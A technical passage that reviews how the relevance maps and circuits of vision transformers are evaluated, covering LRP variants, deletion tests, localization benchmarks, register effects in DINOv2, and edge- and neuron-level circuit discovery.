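$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \big(A_{ij}\,v_jW_O\big)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial\,\text{head}(i)}$$

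The first factor is the vector that token $j$ contributes to token $i$, and the second is the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise the score most. The product therefore depends on the value vector, the output matrix and the class, which rollout leaves out. Like any gradient, it is reliable only for small changes.

Removing the negative products can discard useful information. Suppose the gradient in layer 2 of the three-token network is 2 for the object and −1 for the background. The products are 0.4 and −0.6, and the second becomes zero. This removes the path through the background patch, including the object information that the patch had collected in layer 1. The map also can't show evidence against the class.

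### Conserving relevance

The relevance $R_\ell$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$ and inputs $a_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_{k} w_{ik}\,a_k}\,R_i$$

If an output with relevance 2 is the sum of contributions 3 and 1, they receive relevance in proportion, 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same, so the final map divides the class score among the pixels instead of only ranking them. But if the contributions are 5 and −4, they receive 10 and −8. Additions at skip connections can produce such extreme values, so Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance there.

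Attention causes a different problem because its output is the product of weights and values that both depend on the image. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that multiplying each token by its gradient, a common shortcut, does not conserve total relevance across an attention head, so some heads receive too much relevance and others too little.

AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) has separate rules for each step inside the attention block. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules. Where the block multiplies attention weights by values, each factor gets half of the relevance. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation around the current scores, which passes relevance on to the scores. It then splits that relevance equally between the queries and the keys. Relevance can therefore reach the tokens that determined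 where a head attends, as well as the information the head collected.

An overlapping group tested this in *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026). The softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as fixed numbers and sending all the relevance through the values retained 82%. But this alternative cannot explain why a head attended to one patch and not another, and on ViT-B its maps located objects less well than the softmax rule's, even though it retained more relevance.

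Many newer vision transformers limit attention to windows or merge patches between layers, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Without such rules, its relevance at the pixels added up to 3.08 times the class score in Swin and to zero in four other models. The maps still looked convincing, and in Swin the brightest pixel fell on the object in 98% of images. HiLRP adds the missing rules, but its relevance at the pixels still added up to only 13% to 77% of the class score.

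Conservation is a useful check for errors like these, but a map can conserve the class score and still be wrong. For example, it could assign the entire score to one random patch.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A more direct check is to remove the parts of the image that a map marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. A deletion test does this by masking pixels in order of relevance and recording accuracy, or the probability of the class, after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these values.

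Suppose a network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9. Masking 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels, starting with those one map rates most relevant, lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Using another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The areas under the curves of probability against fraction masked are 0.23 and 0.54, so the first map ranks the decisive pixels higher. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

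Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with the most relevant, and measured the accuracy of a ViT-Base. They also tried masking the least relevant pixels first, which should preserve accuracy if the map is good. The last column shows how well the maps matched the outlines of objects in a separate test.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
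|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Basic LRP | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks. It weights each channel of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then adds up the weighted channels.

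Rollout did clearly better than last-layer attention, and the gradient-weighted method improved on rollout by three points in one direction and one in the other. Most of the gain over last-layer attention remained without tracing several layers. When Chefer and colleagues applied their rule to the last layer only, the scores were 18.0 and 52.4. Accounting for how the last layer's attention affects the class evidently helped more than tracing where the information in its patches came from.

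Gradient-weighted attention also did better than rollout in newer work. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches one at a time, first from most to least important and then in reverse. The score is the area under the curve for the reverse order minus the area for the first order, so higher is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, a gradient-weighted attention method called AGCAM 0.37, and the paper's own BiCAM 0.38. The gap was much larger in a two-class test on VOC photographs, where rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM 0.46.

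*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also reports better scores for rollout than for Grad-CAM. On a very small vision transformer, rollout had a deletion score of 0.22 and Grad-CAM 0.49, no better than the 0.48 for a random order. On MVTec, a collection of images for detecting product defects, rollout did better than last-layer attention, as in Chefer and colleagues' test, but RISE beat both. RISE masks an image at random many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image, so it measures something close to what a deletion test measures.

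That comparison applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, which may explain the method's poor score. If it used the layer's output, the gradients for all the patch tokens were zero, because only the class token's final vector reaches the classifier. Chefer and colleagues avoided this problem by applying Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention weights, and Nishankar and colleagues avoided it by using the tokens that enter the last block. Results reported for Grad-CAM can therefore differ greatly depending on where in the model it was applied.

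### Masked images are unlike training images

Most networks are not trained on photographs with half their pixels painted grey. If accuracy falls on such an image, the network may have lost evidence, or the grey areas themselves may have disrupted its prediction. Suppose that masking any 20 patches lowers the goldfinch probability by at least 0.3, and that masking the 20 that cover the bird lowers it by 0.4. Then 0.3 of that drop would have occurred wherever the mask was placed. A mask can also add evidence, since a bird-shaped mask still shows the bird's outline.

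Comparing each map with a random masking order partly answers the objection, because both mask the same number of pixels. The gap between 0.22 and 0.48 on the small transformer is too large to come from grey pixels alone. But masking relevant patches tends to leave one large hole, while masking random patches leaves many small ones, and the two patterns may affect the network differently.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* subtracts the curve for one masking order from the curve for the other. This cancels any loss that depends only on the number of masked patches, because such a loss lowers both curves equally. It does not cancel losses that depend on the shape of the masked region.

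Another reply is the ROAR benchmark ("remove and retrain"), in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from both the training and test images, then trained a new network on the masked training images. The test images then resemble those the network was trained on. However, the new network may learn to use evidence that the original did not use, so its accuracy is a more direct measure of the information left in the images than of the information the original network used.

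Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can process an image with patches left out instead of painted grey. Attention works with any number of tokens, and the position embeddings still indicate where the remaining patches were in the image. Leaving patches out avoids artificial colours and edges, but an image with only a few patches is still unusual for most models. MAE is an exception because it is trained to fill in missing patches.

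None of these replies fully solves the problem. Deletion scores are best used to compare maps on one network with one kind of mask. Papers also differ on whether a larger or smaller area under the deletion curve is better. *DAVE* (2026) counts a larger area as better because it takes stability under deletion as the goal, and it reports flatter curves for its method than for AttnLRP or the method of Chefer and colleagues.

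### Finding the object is a different test

Many comparisons are instead based on whether a map highlights the object. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of their results for ViT-B/16. Saliency is the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image.

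| Method | Brightest pixel inside the object's box | Share of the map on the object | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 56% | −0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 85% | 40% | −0.004 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | | −0.009 |
| Saliency | 65% | 30% | −0.027 |
| Rollout | 64% | | −0.023 |
| Random map | 61% | 18% | |

The boxes cover so much of each photograph that a random pixel falls inside 61% of the time, and rollout does hardly better. Its maps were by far the most stable under small changes to the image, but they were also nearly flat, so they had little that could change. Even with Grad-CAM, almost half of the map fell outside the object's outline.

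A map that finds the object isn't necessarily faithful. When Gandelsman and colleagues' CLIP models mistook land birds for water birds because of the background, a faithful map would have highlighted the water. A map can also score well without using any information from the network. In the *HiLRP* study, the same bright spot in the middle of every image had the best average precision of all the methods, because ImageNet photographs tend to show a large object in the centre.

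The faithfulness correlation in the last column is supposed to avoid this problem. It changes a random set of pixels, measures how much the class score changes, and correlates this with the relevance of those pixels. The averages for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single images varied by about 0.23. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

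The *HiLRP* paper attributes this to the networks' robustness, arguing that masking even an important region barely changes the score. The deletion tests contradict this as a general claim, since masking in different orders produced very different accuracies. A likelier reason is that the benchmark altered only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give different results.

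As an alternative, the *HiLRP* study compares maps with Shapley values. The Shapley value of an image part is the average change in the class score when that part is added to a random selection of the other parts. On a Swin network, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within the uncertainty for 50 images. HiLRP was clearly better only on EfficientViT (0.42 against 0.08), which uses a different form of attention. Shapley values have a sound mathematical basis, but calculating them also requires images with missing parts.

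These results don't establish which method from 2025 and 2026 is best, because the papers on BiCAM, DAVE and HiLRP each compare their method with older ones, on different networks and with different metrics. The two benchmarks by Nishankar and colleagues also aren't independent of each other, because most of their scores for older methods are identical. The most consistent result is that Chefer and colleagues' method and AGCAM, which both weight attention by class gradients, did better than rollout in the ImageNet deletion tests.

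### Attention maps in large models with registers

Registers remove the bright spots in the background of DINOv2's attention maps, so the maps look more like explanations. Lappe and Giese tested whether they also explain more, using the four published sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. With registers, the last layer's attention output for the class token has two parts:

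$$o_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map over the patches leaves out the class token's attention to registers. On average across heads and COCO images, the class tokens of the Small and Base models attended mainly to patches, while those of the Large and giant models attended more to registers. For some images, the giant model's class token gave almost no attention to the patches.

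Lappe and Giese's CKA comparison supports the same conclusion, since the patch part alone nearly reproduced the full output in the Small and Base models but not in the giant one. The results were similar on COCO and ImageNet.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, with one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on each part. With the patch part alone, it performed poorly in the two larger models. They conclude that class information does not come from the patches in the last layer. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because a classifier trained on the patch part alone might detect class information that this one missed. But the model's own output combines both parts, so the result shows that the patch part is a poor substitute for the whole.

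An attention map can look clean and still be misleading. For one photograph, the giant model's map had no artifacts, but the cosine similarity between the patch part of the attention output and the full output was −0.0092. The features that the map describes were therefore nearly orthogonal to the output it was supposed to explain. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for every image.

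Suppose the patch part of the output is (1, 0) for images of both a goldfinch and a canary, while the register part is (0, 3) for the goldfinch and (0, −3) for the canary. The full outputs, (1, 3) and (1, −3), differ only because of the registers, so a map of the patches that supplied (1, 0) would not show how the model distinguishes the birds.

Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. Lappe and Giese studied the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. They compared the lengths of two vectors in the last layer: the one the class token collects from patches and the one its skip connection carries over. Both mattered in the three smaller models, whose class token changed direction sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, the carried-over vector dominated, and the class token was already close to its final direction one layer earlier. Using CKA, they confirmed that the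 vector collected from patches poorly represented the larger models' output.

Lappe and Giese suspect, but did not test directly, that very large models can finish most of the summary before the last layer because they have more capacity than the training task requires. Their results concern only the last layer. The registers and the carried-over class token got their information from the patches in earlier layers, so the object's pixels may still have determined the output, even though it can't be traced back to them through the last layer's weights.

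They found no such disconnect in smaller DINOv2 models, including the widely used Base model. For future models, they recommend leaving out registers and keeping the class token out of the hidden layers, so that the final summary has to come from the patches. Such a model might again store global information in background patches, so they also suggest training patch tokens to resemble their neighbours, which another group found removes high-norm tokens.

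The recommendation might reduce accuracy somewhat, since registers slightly improved the official DINOv2 models on ImageNet. But Touvron and colleagues added the class token only at the end of a small supervised network without losing accuracy. Lappe and Giese did not train the kind of model they propose, and they call for a comparison between models of equal size. Even in such a model, the patches would have exchanged information before the class token collected it, so the class token's attention map would show which patch tokens formed the summary, but not which pixels their information came from.

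## Which connections inside the network produce a class prediction

A relevance map marks places in an image, but it doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks carried the evidence from those places to the class score. To find that route, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the logits. Later components can use anything that earlier ones added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these edges sufficient to produce a particular behaviour, such as recognising zebras.

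To test a circuit, researchers restrict the network to the circuit's edges and measure its performance again. If $\mathcal{M}(E)$ is the score with all edges $E$ and $\mathcal{M}(E_C)$ the score with only the circuit's edges, the circuit is faithful when

$$\mathcal{M}(E) - \mathcal{M}(E_C) \leq \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$.

Selecting edges instead of whole components matters when a component affects the output through several paths. Suppose a neuron lowers the zebra logit by 2 directly and raises it by 2 through a neuron in the next layer. Removing the neuron leaves the logit unchanged, but cutting just one path changes it by 2. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a small handwritten-digit classifier, where one neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but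 contributed little to the logit for 3 because its strong positive and negative paths cancelled out.

Researchers developed edge-based circuits on language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to vision transformers with a method called visual circuit discovery (Vi-CD).

### Removing the object from the image

A circuit search needs pairs of inputs that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains the evidence for the behaviour. In text, changing a word or two is often enough to create such a pair. For example, a language model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna", and replacing the names removes the information it needs without changing the rest of the text.

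A zebra in a photograph can cover dozens of patches, and its stripes, legs and outline are all evidence for the class. Swapping a single patch token would leave most of that evidence in place. Painting over the whole animal would remove the evidence, but it would cause the same problem as the masks in deletion tests.

Żukowska and colleagues therefore use a dataset in which one program has outlined the object in each photograph and another has replaced it with plausible background. For each class, they take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly and pair each with its edited copy.

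They run the network on both versions and mix the results. Let $r_u(x)$ be what component $u$ adds to the residual stream for the original photograph, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it adds for the edited one. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The input to component $v$ is then

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

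This is activation patching applied to edges. Cutting an edge replaces what the receiver gets from the sender with the sender's output for the photograph without the zebra. That output is closer to the network's normal activity than the zeros that made registers look so important.

Suppose an MLP block receives a single number from each of three heads.

| Head responds to | Output, original photo | Output, zebra removed | Effect of cutting its edge |
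|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Legs | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With all edges intact, the block receives 7. If only the edge from the stripes head stays in the circuit, the block receives 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5.

### Cutting one edge at a time

Vi-CD chooses the edges with ACDC, a procedure from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the logits, cutting one edge at a time and measuring how much the target class's logit changes. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays cut for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

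This takes at least one test per edge. By a simple count, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 11,611 edges if each head has its own incoming edges. To save time, Vi-CD gives the heads in each layer a shared attention-input node, so an incoming edge feeds either all 12 heads or none. The heads still send their outputs separately, and the total falls to 2,041 edges.

The saving makes the circuits coarser, so they can't show that one head depends on an earlier component's output while another head in the same layer doesn't. Queries, keys and values also share the same input, so an edge into attention may affect where a head attends, what it passes on, or both. Because each edge covers all the tokens, a circuit doesn't show which patches exchanged information.

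### Small circuits for single classes

In a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy on their target class with roughly 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. The circuits in OpenCLIP were also accurate with very few edges.

Żukowska and colleagues chose a threshold for each class so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the network's performance. The circuits' high accuracy therefore partly results from this choice, and their small number of edges is more informative. They write that they extracted circuits for every ImageNet class, but their appendix gives thresholds for only 20, half of which come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes.

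They compared Vi-CD with two methods that need less computation, using the same simplified graph. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the edges. A refinement, EAP-IG, adds up gradients at several steps between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be zero even when the edge matters.

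EAP did hardly better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG did better, but its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's to reach comparable accuracy. A similar gap exists in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that EAP-IG preserved 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while ACDC preserved 79% to 99%. They point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the selected edges may not form a working route. Sequential pruning avoids much of this problem because it tests each edge in the network left by earlier cuts.

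Related classes had more similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or fish, and the revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles. The search is therefore unlikely to be picking an arbitrary set of edges that happens to work.

Żukowska and colleagues also found a circuit in OpenCLIP for written words. When they weakened the signal along its edges, the share of images that the model misclassified because of a large misleading word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

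### Why repeated runs find different circuits

If a class had a single mechanism, repeated searches should find the same edges. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number in at least one of them, was usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

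Two circuits of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.7 share about 165 edges, and each has about 35 of its own. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.05. The search is therefore much more consistent than chance, but a diagram from a single run would include many edges that another run would leave out. Only 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class.

Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. In both models, most edges from heads to MLP blocks or to later attention appeared in fewer than half of the runs. The circuits are therefore least reliable for attention heads, which exchange information between patches.

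Żukowska and colleagues reply that the variation reflects redundancy in the network, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. This redundancy would make the results of sequential pruning unstable. Suppose two heads detect stripes, and either is enough. If the search cuts the first head's edge, the second head's edge becomes necessary and stays. A slightly different photograph could lead to the opposite choice, and a reader could not tell from either circuit that the network has both heads.

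Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this idea in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for one task, copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The conditions differed only in word frequency. The circuits' edges differed between conditions, but edges found with words of one frequency also helped with words of another. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

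That supports the reply, since different circuits did perform the same computation. But it also suggests that many edges outside the shared core are by-products of the search and not parts of alternative mechanisms. The equivalent test for a vision transformer would run only the edges shared by all 20 circuits for a class.

Some of the variation probably comes from the small samples. The overlap between runs grew steadily as Żukowska and colleagues raised the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so larger samples might make the circuits even more stable.

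### What the accuracy figures leave out

The grass head in the table shows a limitation of keeping the background. Its output is the same for both versions of the photograph, so cutting its edge changes nothing and the search removes that edge, even though the network might still need the grass to recognise the zebra. Żukowska and colleagues consider keeping the background an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But as a result, their circuits can't show whether a classifier relies on the background, as CLIP did when it mistook land birds for water birds. Pairing each photograph with a copy that has the same animal in front of a different background would test for this.

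Accuracy on the target class is also a narrow measure. A circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would score 100% on photographs of zebras. The search doesn't penalise such a circuit, because it only measures how close the zebra logit stays to its original value on images that contain a zebra.

Circuits for a convolutional network show how misleading this measure can be. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) selected neurons for each class in ResNet-101 and set the rest to zero. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the full network classified 7% of the images correctly and the circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is not reproducing what the network does, though Anani and colleagues present the result as better generalisation. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose images show objects outside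 the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which suggests that they often output their own class when the object isn't there.

Vi-CD's circuits may do this less, because the edges outside the circuit carry normal activity instead of zeros. Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits for two classes and found that the merged circuit could distinguish the classes without further training. This is a better test than accuracy on one class, but it covers only pairs from Imagenette, such as churches and golf balls. Running the zebra circuit on photographs of horses would be a harder test.

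### Circuits of neurons

Most earlier work on circuits in vision models selected neurons. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the first neuron's activation by its effect on the second. It then chooses a fixed number of neurons per layer and revises the choice until the selected neurons have the strongest links to each other.

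In InceptionV1, a convolutional network, this method recovered every neuron of a car circuit that other researchers had traced by hand. In that circuit, detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed a car detector. The method's main limitation is that it selects a fixed number of neurons per layer, although a concept may need many neurons in one layer and few in the next.

Their test of what a circuit represents is more specific than measuring accuracy on a target class. They retrained the network on composite images, each showing objects from two classes, such as a sports car and a loafer. When they disabled the sports-car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer, so it could still recognize the loafer but not the car.

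Anani and colleagues address the instability of circuits directly. They run a search 1,000 times, each time deleting every image with a probability of 60%, and keep only neurons that the search selects in more than 95% of the runs. With deletion probability $p$ and required agreement $\tau$, the result provably stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

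images, with 99.9% confidence. For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to a single image out of the 50 they used per class.

On ImageNet photographs, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-101's circuits from 83% to 95%. In ViT-B/16, accuracy differed from that of ordinary circuits by at most about two percentage points. The ViT-B/16 circuits consist only of output neurons of the MLP blocks and include all the connections between the chosen neurons, so they don't show which connections matter. In the language models they tested, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

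Certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.973 between runs, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD. The figures are not directly comparable, because the certified runs all started from the same images and differed only in the random deletions, whereas Żukowska and colleagues drew new photographs each time. The certification method also works with edges, as Anani and colleagues show for the language model GPT-2, so it could in principle make Vi-CD's circuits more stable. This would take a lot of computation, because the 1,000 runs are fast only when a method can compute each image's scores once and reuse them. Vi-CD can't reuse its scores, because the score for an edge depends on which edges it has already cut.

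### Circuits of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, build circuits from features instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoders that Ding and colleagues used for abstract concepts. Its features in each layer help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

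The learned weights give a strength $w_{s\to t}$ for the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$. Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \cdot w_{s\to t}$$

A link's value is its strength multiplied by how often its two features coincide. A link of strength 3 between features that coincide 1% of the time gets a value of 0.03, while a link of strength 1 between features that coincide 20% of the time gets 0.2. To test these values, the ten features most strongly linked to a class were replaced with their averages. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP and from 70% to 44% in a supervised ViT. When random features were replaced instead, accuracy was 66% in both models.

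These circuits can reveal the reliance on background that Vi-CD hides. Chen and colleagues looked for features that are strongly linked to a class but seldom occur with it in a varied set of photographs. In a supervised ViT-B/16, they found a graffiti feature linked to freight cars and a bird-feeder feature linked to hummingbirds.

They also compared CLIP's circuits for birds on land and birds on water, and averaged out the features that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy for water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%. Removing random active features instead lowered it to 22%. Accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. They don't report results for birds on water, so some of the gain could come from a general shift towards answering "water bird".

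Feature circuits are less informative about how patches combine information. Chen and colleagues sum each feature's links over all token positions. Their transcoder models the MLP blocks and captures attention only indirectly. Their circuits can therefore link a bird feeder to the hummingbird class without showing how information about the feeder moved from its patches to the class token.
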